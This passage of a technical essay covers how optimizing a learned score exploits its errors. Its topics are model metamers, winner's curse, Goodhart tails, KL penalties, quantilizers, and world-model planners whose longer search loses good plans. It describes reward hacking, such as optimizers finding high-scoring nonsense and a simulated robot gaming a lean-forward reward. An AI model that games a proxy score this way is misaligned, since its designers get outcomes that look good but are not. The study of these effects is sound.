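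In the reversible network, no two images have the same complete representation, so the information needed to tell them apart was still present. A second classifier that read only the unused part of the representation identified the correct class better than the original scores did.

Jacobsen and colleagues traced the problem to the cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for training classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Training with this loss encourages a network to extract enough evidence to predict the label, but not to use other clues once one is sufficient. To test this, the researchers added a single pixel to the left edge of each training image of a digit, at a position that revealed the answer. The reversible network made no errors in training, but it misclassified 57% of the test images, which lacked the pixel.

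The alternative loss adds a second classifier that learns to predict the class from the unused part of the representation, and it trains the main network to make this impossible. All the evidence about the class then has to go into the scores. The error rate without the extra pixel fell to 35%, and exchanging the unused parts of two representations now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. That error rate is still poor for such a simple task, and the method requires a reversible network, which most encoders are not. But the diagnosis applies to any goal feature trained to predict a label. If a diamond's shape was enough to identify it in training, the training did not push the feature to depend on hardness or weight as well.

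### Images that match a network's activations

In perception research, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look or sound the same to people, such as two mixtures of light that appear to be the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activations at a chosen layer for a natural image, then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations nearly matched. They kept a result only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of images and the network put both images in the same class. Because the search matches a whole layer, the two images have nearly the same internal representation at that layer, not just equal scores.

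People then sorted the images into 16 categories. If a network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognize its metamer of a bird as a bird. They recognized metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the originals, but recognition declined in later layers and was near chance at the latest ones, where many of the images looked like noise. The researchers found this decline in all ten standard image networks they tested and in two speech networks, where people had to identify one of 793 words.

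Feather and colleagues also tested four networks that had learned, without labels, to give similar representations to different views of the same image. Recognition of their metamers also approached chance in the final layers. These networks learned without the cross-entropy loss, so that loss can't be the whole explanation. This result is also more relevant to a robot whose goal is a target representation, because general-purpose encoders often learn without labels.

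Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize in every image network where the researchers tried it. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. Even after adversarial training, people recognized late-layer metamers less well than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to attack did not significantly predict how recognizable the metamers were (correlation 0.31). The two can differ because a network resists attacks if images that look the same to people receive the same classification, whereas recognizable metamers require that images with the same representation look alike to people. A designer therefore learns little about an encoder's collisions from its score on a robustness benchmark.

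Colliding images can be recognizable pictures. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) shows images of canoes, a ladybug, balloons, volleyballs and bell peppers that a network represents almost exactly as it represents a picture of sunglasses. These images were optimized, so they don't show whether a robot could produce a collision by arranging real objects.

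### Collisions shared by several networks

A second encoder could expose a collision in the first if it doesn't share that collision. Feather and colleagues found that other networks generally failed to recognize late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50, which suggests that many collisions are specific to one network. In the small-network experiments of Stevinson and colleagues, by contrast, attacks transferred almost perfectly when correlations in the data spanned all the classes. However, a metamer made for one network is an easy test for a second. If a planner's score depended on both encoders, its search would favour images that satisfied both.

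Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) ran a search of this kind in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, requiring a single image to match the activations of several networks. When they used four convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, even late-layer metamers remained recognizable. On average across the groups of networks they tried, other networks gave 42% of late-layer metamers the same class as the original, compared with usually less than 20% in earlier experiments. They did not test the metamers on people, but Feather and colleagues had found that people and other networks tend to recognize the same metamers.

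An image that has to match the original's representation in several convolutional networks at once seems to keep more of the original's content, which is what a designer would want from a combined goal. The benefit depends on which networks are used, since four ordinary vision transformers together still produced unrecognizable metamers. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking metamers, but other networks often misclassified them.

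In a later study of many more networks, *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) used 80 image networks from 15 architecture families to predict the responses of two visual areas of the brain. They made 9,000 metamers, each preserving the predictions of every model in one family, and measured how much the predictions of the other families changed. On a scale where 1 is the average squared difference between two unrelated photographs, the change was 0.09 within the family and 0.41 in other families. A network with a different architecture would therefore detect part of the change but might still treat the images as more alike than two unrelated photographs.

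The problem extends beyond images and sounds to graph networks, which classify items using both their features and the links between them. Xu and colleagues studied these networks on datasets including Cora, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations. They kept the links fixed and looked for new features that would produce the same first-layer activations. For a standard graph network, the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the originals, yet the network put 96% of the papers in the same class as before.

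When they changed the links instead, they could not find metamers. Graphs with almost the same structure as the original kept the same class for only about 80% of the items. So the same kind of network can be far too insensitive to one part of its input and quite sensitive to another. Replacing the ReLUs, widening the layers, adding skip connections and training adversarially all reduced the insensitivity to features, but none removed it.

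### Why language models avoid exact collisions

However, a decoder-only transformer, the usual type of language model, almost surely gives different prompts different representations at the last token (a token is a word or part of a word), as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A map with this property is called injective. "Almost surely" means that the probability of an exception is zero when training starts from random weights.

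The linear encoder shows why this is possible. If x₁ + x₂ becomes x₁ + 1.001x₂, the diamond gives 1 and the replica gives 1.001, so they no longer collide exactly. A diamond of strength 1.001 would still match the replica if inputs could take any value, but if every input must be 0 or 1, no exact collisions remain. Prompts are similarly restricted because a model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The number of possible prompts is therefore enormous but finite, and their representations are isolated points in a high-dimensional space.

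The proof treats the squared distance between any two prompts' representations as a function of the model's weights. In a transformer made of suitably smooth components, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights that separates the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same representation, and the same is true for all pairs together because there are finitely many. They also show that gradient descent cannot map a set of weights with positive volume into a set with none, so training doesn't create collisions either.

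Two different prompts can have the same representation only under a condition such as two tokens starting with exactly the same representation, or a component rounding numbers. The researchers compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs for each model, and found no two with the same representation. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, using the representations at every position.

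The theorem does not establish how far apart two representations are. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. By the bound given at the start, a weighted sum needs weights with a length of at least 1,000 to turn a distance of 0.001 into a score difference of 1. Weights that large would also amplify many irrelevant differences. Most of the image results above concern near collisions of this kind. A similar theorem for image networks would not rule out model metamers, because they match a layer only approximately. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem.

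von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured how close language models come to colliding. No pair of sampled prompts collided in Llama and Qwen models at full precision, or when 8 bits stored each activation, but a small number did at 4 bits. In the worst cases, the distance between representations per differing token also shrank as prompts became longer. These experiments used sampled prompts. A search for two texts that differ in some intended property but have nearly the same representation would be a harder test.

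A score can also give many texts the same value even when the representations are injective. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from representations to the full set of probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens, so different texts normally produce different outputs if precision is unlimited. But a readout that only reports pass or fail, rounds its score or picks the most likely answer gives the same result for a huge number of different texts. Scores that are close but not equal can be just as harmful, because an optimizer may accept a slightly lower score for a text that is much easier to produce.

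The theorem implies that a wrongly approved text never has exactly the same representation as a good one, so some readout could separate them, though it may be difficult for a designer to find. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that an input can be hard to recover efficiently even from a representation that determines it. If a readout did reconstruct the whole text, the designer would still need a way to judge whether the text was good, which is what the learned score was supposed to do.

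## Why search concentrates on false activations

A goal feature's error rate in training can be a poor predictor of its error rate on the states a planner picks for their high scores, because picking the highest score tends to select states whose scores are too high.

Economists call this effect the winner's curse when it occurs in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the winner is often the one who overestimated it most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites figures from a review of the subject. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Bidders did worse as competition increased, with groups of three or four earning part of the predicted profit and groups of six or seven losing money.

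When a system searches for high scores, the candidates play the role of the bidders. Write the score of a candidate as S = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. A candidate that comes out on top of a thousand others probably has a high V, but it probably also has a high X. If V is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ_V², and X is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ_X² and independent of V, the expected true value given the score is

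E[V | S = s] = μ + (s − μ) · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

When the true value and the error have equal variances, half of any surplus over the mean is error, on average. If μ is 0 and both variances are 1, the best of 100 candidates has an average score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between score and true value grows with the number of candidates, but so does the true value. This kind of error therefore makes scores misleading without making search harmful.

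A designer can remove the disappointment by using the formula to shrink every score toward the mean. In 10,000 simulated experiments, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found that among the experiments that passed a significance test, raw estimates were too high on average, while shrunken estimates were not. But shrinking all scores by the same factor doesn't change their order, so the search picks the same candidate. It picks a different one only if the designer knows that some scores are less reliable than others.

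Good average accuracy doesn't help much either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on past data, then uses it to choose a treatment. The model predicts that the chosen treatment's outcome will be at least half as good as the best achievable one, but the real outcome is zero. The chosen treatment is in a part of the range where the model is much less accurate than it is on average.

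### A one-in-a-thousand error under search

False activations can produce the same result with very simple numbers. Suppose that in some starting distribution, 10% of outcomes have the intended property and score 1. Another 0.1% are false activations, which lack the property but score 2. The remaining 89.9% score 0. The simplest search is best-of-n, which draws n outcomes from the starting distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. It returns a false activation whenever the sample contains at least one, which happens with probability

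1 − 0.999ⁿ.

It returns an outcome with the property if the sample contains at least one of those and no false activations. The probability of this is 0.999ⁿ − 0.899ⁿ.

| Samples n | Has the property | False activation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 1.0% | 34.5% |
| 44 | 94.8% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | under 0.1% |

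Search works very well at first, but its success rate peaks at 44 samples and then declines, while the average score keeps rising. At around 2,300 samples, search does no better than a single random draw. Language models trained on a learned score often show the same rise and fall.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain why ordinary tests can miss this. Let Q(u) be the average true value of outcomes at quantile u of the score, so that Q(0.99) describes outcomes that beat 99% of the others. The expected true value of best-of-n is then

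∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ shifts toward u = 1. At n = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. Best-of-n depends roughly on the top 1/n of the scores, so a flaw confined to the top fraction δ has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. In the example, δ is 0.001, so n must approach 1,000. Such a flaw would barely change the result of a benchmark that averages over all outcomes, and a trial with ten samples probably wouldn't reveal it either.

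If false activations become ten times rarer, best-of-n needs about ten times as many samples to return one 63% of the time, 10,000 instead of 1,000. That may be enough for a system that only draws samples, but it's less reassuring for one that follows gradients, because gradients can lead it toward a false activation that random sampling would almost never produce.

### When high scores stop being informative

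In the example, every false activation scores exactly 2. If errors instead vary continuously, the result depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get larger.

Keep the base rate of 10%, but give every outcome a random error that is independent of whether it has the property. Outcomes with the property start from 1 and the others from 0. To score at least t, an outcome with the property needs an error of at least t − 1, while one without it needs an error of at least t. The odds of the property among outcomes that score at least t are therefore the original odds, 1 to 9, multiplied by

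Pr[X ≥ t − 1] / Pr[X ≥ t].

The table gives the resulting share of outcomes that have the property for three error distributions: a normal with standard deviation 1, a Laplace with scale 1 (whose tail shrinks exponentially), and a power law with Pr[X ≥ t] = 1/t².

| Score of at least | Normal error | Laplace error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 23% | 20% |
| 5 | 92% | 23% | 15% |
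| 10 | over 99.9% | 23% | 12% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 23% | 10% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a very high score is nearly conclusive evidence of the property. With the power law, an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99. A score of 100 is therefore evidence of an enormous error but almost no evidence of the property, and the selected outcomes are no better than average. Gui and colleagues proved that these three patterns hold whenever the true value has upper and lower limits and the error is independent of it.

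The power law is an example of a heavy-tailed distribution, one whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a version of the result that also covers true values without an upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The theorem assumes that

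- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: if two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it;
- the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X, meaning that tᵖ Pr[V > t] / Pr[X > t] goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

Under these conditions, E[V | S ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows. If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail, and V has no upper limit and is independent of the error, the expected true value grows without limit.

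Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Without it, even normal errors can be harmful. In their example, V has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary candidates with large errors, so the true value stops improving. They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the ordinary candidates need the smallest errors to reach a given score. Gui and colleagues proved more generally that if the spread of a normal error depends on the true value, extreme selection ends at whichever true value has the largest spread. If that value is low, the search ends up worse than picking at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for heavy-tailed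 errors that tend to be largest where the goal is lowest.

A goal feature could plausibly have this kind of dependence, because training corrects it on common states, many of which may be good ones, and leaves its errors on strange states uncorrected. The one-in-a-thousand example is an extreme case, because only outcomes without the property have any error. Search fails there even though scores never exceed 2, so heavy tails aren't necessary for failure.

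### Penalizing distance from the starting policy

Developers who train language models on a learned score usually limit the search with a penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard reason: without one, the model may drift far from its starting behaviour and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the starting policy π₀,

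D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over all outcomes y,

which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Training tries to maximize the average score minus β times this divergence. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started.

The best policy has a simple formula. Define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(S(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives S(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the score turns the objective into

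β log Z − β D(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that sampling from π\* exactly is impractical for a language model because Z is a sum over all possible texts. Training can only approximate π\*.

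In the example, the formula multiplies the probability of outcomes with the property by exp(1/β) and the probability of false activations by exp(2/β), then divides both by Z. The ratio of false activations to outcomes with the property is therefore 0.01 · exp(1/β), which reaches 1 when β is 1/ln 100, or about 0.22.

| Penalty weight β | Has the property | False activation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
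| 1 | 23.1% | 0.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5 | 43.7% | 3.2% | 53.1% |
| 0.29 | 62.5% | 19.6% | 17.9% |
| 0.22 | 49.1% | 46.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | under 0.1% |

Even at its best setting, the KL-optimal policy has a success rate of only 62.5%, compared with 94.8% for best-of-44. The KL-optimal policy depends on how far false activations outscore outcomes with the property, whereas best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If false activations scored 10 instead of 2, the table for best-of-n would stay the same, but under the KL penalty they would become as common as outcomes with the property at β = 1.95, when each would make up only 13.5% of the total. If they scored 1.01, the penalty would work very well. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) likewise concludes that reweighting under a KL penalty can amplify the errors of a learned reward that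 departs from true quality.

With heavy-tailed scores, the penalty can fail completely. Kwa and colleagues proved that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting policy. If scores exceed t with probability 1/t², for example, their average is 2. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand roughly doubles the average, with a divergence of about 0.006. Raising the probability of a score above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million adds just as much, with a divergence of about 0.00001. Either way, the policy behaves as before in almost every case, so its true value need not improve. The proof doesn't assume that the error is independent of the true value.

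Real reward models may not be like this. The two open models that Kwa and colleagues examined mostly appeared to have light-tailed scores. The researchers also searched for high-scoring nonsense with an optimizer that repeatedly replaces tokens to raise the score, and the penalty worked well against it. The best text they found was so improbable under the starting model that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.03. The same divergence would be enough to limit a policy to roughly the top-scoring two in a million responses.

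The penalty therefore protects against false activations that the starting policy almost never produces, unless their scores are extremely high. This protection depends on the starting policy being a good guide to where the score can be trusted. In return, the designer gives up good outcomes that the starting policy rarely produces, since the penalty counts against them as heavily as against bad ones with the same probability and score.

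Other measures of divergence respond more strongly to large increases in probability. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that approach the KL divergence as their order α approaches 1. For α = 2, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y) times the amount by which the score exceeds some threshold. A score of 2 then counts for about twice as much as a score of 1, instead of exponentially more. In the example, a threshold of 0 gives a success rate of 98%. Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed limit on these divergences also limits the average score, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, but this doesn't guarantee that the true value improves.

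### Quantilizers

The Rényi divergence of infinite order depends only on the largest factor by which the policy has increased the probability of anything. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already proposed an agent that limits this factor directly, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution could, for example, consist of actions a person might take.

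The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the base distribution and scales up what remains by a factor of 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. A failure with probability p in the base distribution therefore has probability at most p/q under the quantilizer. The expected value of any loss that is never negative also grows by at most a factor of 1/q.

In the example, the top 1% of outcomes consists of all the false activations (0.1% of outcomes) and some of the outcomes with the property (0.9%). A quantilizer with q = 1% therefore produces 10% false activations, the maximum the guarantee allows. With q = 10%, it produces 1% false activations and 99% outcomes with the property, the best result of any method so far. With q = 0.1%, it produces only false activations. To choose q well, the designer needs to know roughly how common both kinds of outcome are.

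Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. Each of its n draws has probability p of being a given failure, so the probability of selecting that failure can't exceed np. Best-of-100 gave 9.5% false activations, close to the 10% from the quantilizer with q = 1%. But a designer can keep q fixed while drawing more samples for a quantilizer, whereas each extra sample in best-of-n weakens the guarantee.

Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee is useful only if the designer knows that the base distribution does reasonably well on whatever the score leaves out, and that the score doesn't underestimate true performance by more than a fixed amount. Under these conditions, a quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee of any strategy. If the score can underestimate performance without limit but can't overestimate it by much, either pure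 imitation or pure optimization has a better guarantee. If the score can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers trained on human play in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the optimizer made it lean until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the optimizers in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 1% also did much better than plain imitation in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. These included a pinball game, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the trained agents had only a sample of the base distribution and only approximated a true quantilizer.

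Quantilizing also protects less well when an agent makes many decisions in a row and quantilizes each one separately. Suppose a failure requires five particular actions, each with a 1% chance in the base distribution. Quantilizing each action with q = 10% can raise each chance to 10%, which makes the whole failure 100,000 times more likely. Quantilizing complete plans avoids this, because it multiplies the probability of the whole sequence by at most 10.

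The base distribution must also make failures rare. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) argues that this is plausible for sensor tampering, which may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. It also argues that choosing randomly among high-reward states works well when genuine ones greatly outnumber corrupted ones. But the same limit applies to successes. If a person would find a certain cure once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% finds it at most once in 10,000.

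### Pessimism where the score is uncertain

The methods above rely on how probable an outcome was at the start. Pessimism relies on an estimate of how trustworthy each score is. It replaces the score with

S(y) − λ u(y),

where u(y) estimates the uncertainty about that score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A false activation in the example loses to an outcome with the property only if its penalty is larger by more than 1, so u has to be high for the false activations in particular. Being high on average for unusual outcomes isn't enough.

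Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, built such an estimate for language models. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then used its prediction error on a new response as u. With the reward model alone, accuracy on a set of school math problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by 512 samples. Subtracting u raised the peak to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% at 512 samples.

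On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks that the small network had not trained on, the reward model alone fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, and the combination fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Choosing the least uncertain response without using the reward model gave 22.1%. The uncertainty estimate therefore still helped on new tasks, but partly because the reward model was so poor there.

Yu and colleagues argue that penalties on the whole distribution are too conservative, because they discourage all unusual responses whether or not the reward model misjudges them. Pessimism can be more selective, but its selectivity depends on its uncertainty estimate, which will miss a false activation that looks familiar. An estimate computed only from the encoder's representation can't detect an exact feature collision, because the false and genuine cases have the same representation. Yu and colleagues' estimate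 may do better, because the small network also processes the response. Pessimism also penalizes unfamiliar outcomes that are good, and a strong enough search may find false activations where both the score and the uncertainty estimate are wrong.

### When more search does no harm

Best-of-n, quantilizers and the KL-optimal policy only reweight outcomes that were already possible under the starting distribution, so they will never return a false activation if that distribution contains none. A planner will never reach one if none of its available actions leads to one.

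Search is also harmless if false activations score lower than outcomes with the property. If they scored 0.9 in the example, best-of-n would return an outcome with the property with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten samples and over 99.99% for 100. The KL-optimal policy would improve steadily as β fell. If both kinds of outcome scored 1 and the search broke ties at random, even unlimited search would return an outcome with the property 99% of the time, because such outcomes are a hundred times more common. If the search also penalized effort, it would choose the easier outcome, as with the picture in the vault.

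More generally, Gui and colleagues proved that more samples never hurt best-of-n if Q(u) never falls, meaning that outcomes with higher scores are at least as good on average. If Q rises and then falls, the result of best-of-n may do the same as n grows, but it can't have more turning points than Q. Khalaf and colleagues found four possible patterns under somewhat different conditions: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline.

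A designer who can check true values can estimate Q from a sample. Gui and colleagues did this for 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, and the highest-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six, all in code generation. But a designer can learn little from a sample of 1,000 outcomes about anything rarer than one in 1,000. If the false activations make up one in a million outcomes, the curve estimated from that sample will almost certainly rise all the way, yet best-of-n with a million samples will return a false activation 63% of the time.

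## Planning toward a goal inside a learned world model

Best-of-n scores outcomes that already exist, but a robot has to choose its actions before it can photograph the result. The V-JEPA 2 robot, for example, scores representations predicted by its second network, a type of network called a latent world model. A plan's score then depends on both the encoder and the predictor, and a search for good scores can exploit errors in either.

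### How the planner searches

Let φ(x_g) be the representation of the goal image x_g. For a candidate action sequence a, the predictor works forward from the representation of the current image, one step at a time, until it reaches ẑ(a), the predicted representation at the end. The predicted cost of the sequence is the squared distance

ĉ(a) = ‖ẑ(a) − φ(x_g)‖².

There are far too many possible sequences to try them all, so most planners of this kind use the cross-entropy method (CEM). Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, describe it with the following settings, which are common in this research:

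1. The planner draws 300 action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. The world model predicts where each sequence leads, and the planner computes its cost.
3. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest costs.
4. It changes the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the 30 it kept, then returns to step 1.

After 30 rounds the planner has scored 9,000 sequences, and it returns the mean of the final distribution as its plan. The robot can carry out the whole plan, or it can carry out the first part, take a new picture and plan again, which is called replanning.

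CEM is a stronger search than best-of-n. With best-of-n, a failure is at most n times as likely as in a single draw. That bound doesn't apply to CEM, because each round samples from a distribution that previous rounds have shifted toward low costs, so CEM can reach sequences that the original distribution would almost never produce.

### Predictor errors and encoder errors

Let s_a be the state that really results from carrying out a. A photograph of this state gives the real cost,

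c(a) = ‖φ(o(s_a)) − φ(x_g)‖².

A plan with a low predicted cost can fail in two ways.

| | Predicted cost | Real cost | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful plan | low | low | yes |
| Predictor error | low | high | no |
| Encoder error | low | low | no |

Suppose the goal image shows a cup on a shelf. In a predictor error, the world model predicts the cup on the shelf, but the arm misses the shelf and the encoder correctly represents the cup on the floor. In an encoder error, the arm leaves the cup in the wrong place, but the encoder represents it as being on the shelf.

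Strictly speaking, only the encoder error is a false activation. A predictor error is a wrong forecast of the goal feature's activation, and the predicted state never occurs. A robot that takes a new picture after a predictor error computes a high cost and can try again, but after an encoder error the new picture appears to confirm success.

Researchers can separate the two errors in a simulator. *PhyLatent* (2026) returns the simulator to the moment of a bad decision, runs the candidates the planner considered, and compares their predicted and real costs. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) also measures the physical result, such as a block's position and angle. It starts every alternative from exactly the same simulator state, so differences in hidden velocities or contacts can't affect the comparison.

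### A longer search can lose a good plan

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether more planning leads to better plans. They ran the search once for each problem, without replanning, and carried out its current plan in the simulator after every iteration. In one task, Wall, an agent has to go through a door to reach a point in another room. The world model was DINO-WM, which adds a predictor to a general-purpose image encoder. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60.

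The predicted cost fell throughout the 30 iterations, but the median real cost rose after the eleventh. Most of these failures must therefore be predictor errors, because encoder errors would have left the real cost low.

To compare planners, Tian and colleagues define the adversarial rate as the share of problems that the final plan fails, among those the plan solved after at least one iteration. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point, and its final plan failed 64 of them, a rate of 52%. They measured the rate for thirteen combinations of task, world model and planner. Some used MPPI, a related planner that averages the sampled sequences, weighting those with lower costs more heavily. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

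| Task | World model | Rate with CEM | Rate with MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% | 68% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% | 32% |
| Reacher (move a two-joint arm) | LeWorldModel | 47% | – |
| Cube (move a cube with an arm) | LeWorldModel | 16% | 17% |
| PushT (push a T-shaped block) | LeWorldModel | 8% | – |
| TwoRoom (go through a door) | LeWorldModel | 7% | 7% |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 6% | – |
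| PushT | DINO-WM | 0% | – |
| PointMaze (steer a ball) | DINO-WM | 0% | – |

Seven of the 13 combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The same world model can lose many good plans on one task and few or none on another.

The cause is the selection effect from the previous section, because CEM also keeps sequences whose cost the predictor underestimates. Tian and colleagues measured this effect on Wall by executing 50 candidates from a single iteration. When two candidates at iteration 10 differed in predicted cost, on average 85% of that difference was also present in their real costs. At iteration 20 the average was only 44%, so the search was choosing mostly on the predictor's errors.

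### Recognizing a bad plan

Rejecting plans that look unusual worked poorly. On problems that CEM had solved at some iteration, Tian and colleagues tried to separate later plans that failed from those that still succeeded. They measured each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final representation to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63.

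These scores fail because they are computed from the predicted future, which the search has already optimized to look like the goal. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real image would be. Pessimism based on an uncertainty estimate has the same weakness.

The actions contain slightly more information. On Wall, scores based on unusually large actions reached 0.61 and 0.63, and limiting every action to the range in the training data lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. But on Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside that range, and the limit left the rate at 16%. There, the predictor failed on combinations of ordinary actions.

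### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' remedy is to check whether the actions in a plan fit their predicted results. They trained a small network h on real recordings to infer the action that led from one representation to the next. During planning, h infers actions from the predicted representations, and the planner compares them with the actions in the plan.

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel predict only one representation for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same place. For example, moving left and then right has the same result as moving right and then left. The network therefore infers only the sum of the actions in each block. On TwoRoom it predicted this sum almost perfectly, while a network trained to infer the five separate actions did no better than guessing their average.

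For a plan with H blocks, the mismatch is

r(a) = (1/H) Σ ‖h(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − sum of the planned actions in block t‖²,

and the planner minimizes ĉ(a) + λ r(a) instead of ĉ(a) alone. If a block's planned actions add up to 10 units to the right, for example, but the predicted representations look like a move of 6, the block contributes (10 − 6)² = 16 to the sum. A good plan beats a failing one if its advantage in mismatch, multiplied by λ, is larger than the failing plan's advantage in predicted cost. The check doesn't have to recognize every bad plan on its own. It only has to change the order of the candidates.

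The table compares this round-trip check with simpler remedies. The numbers are success rates for a single search, without replanning.

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 iterations | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| CEM, actions kept in range | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| CEM, stopped at its best iteration | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| CEM with the round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

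The check lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 10% and increased planning time by at most 3.1%. A penalty on disagreement among five predictors, a common remedy in reinforcement learning, reached only 0.61 on Wall. With replanning, the check raised success on Cube from 0.70 to 0.81 but made almost no difference on Wall. The standard benchmark on Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse.

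However, the check is also a learned score that the search can exploit. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of iterations, success on Wall fell from 0.76 to 0.65 even with the check. The check didn't significantly help any of the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and in one of them success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. They recommend measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems before adding the check. Measuring it requires a simulator, or a robot that can safely carry out bad plans.

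### The labels behind the Wall result

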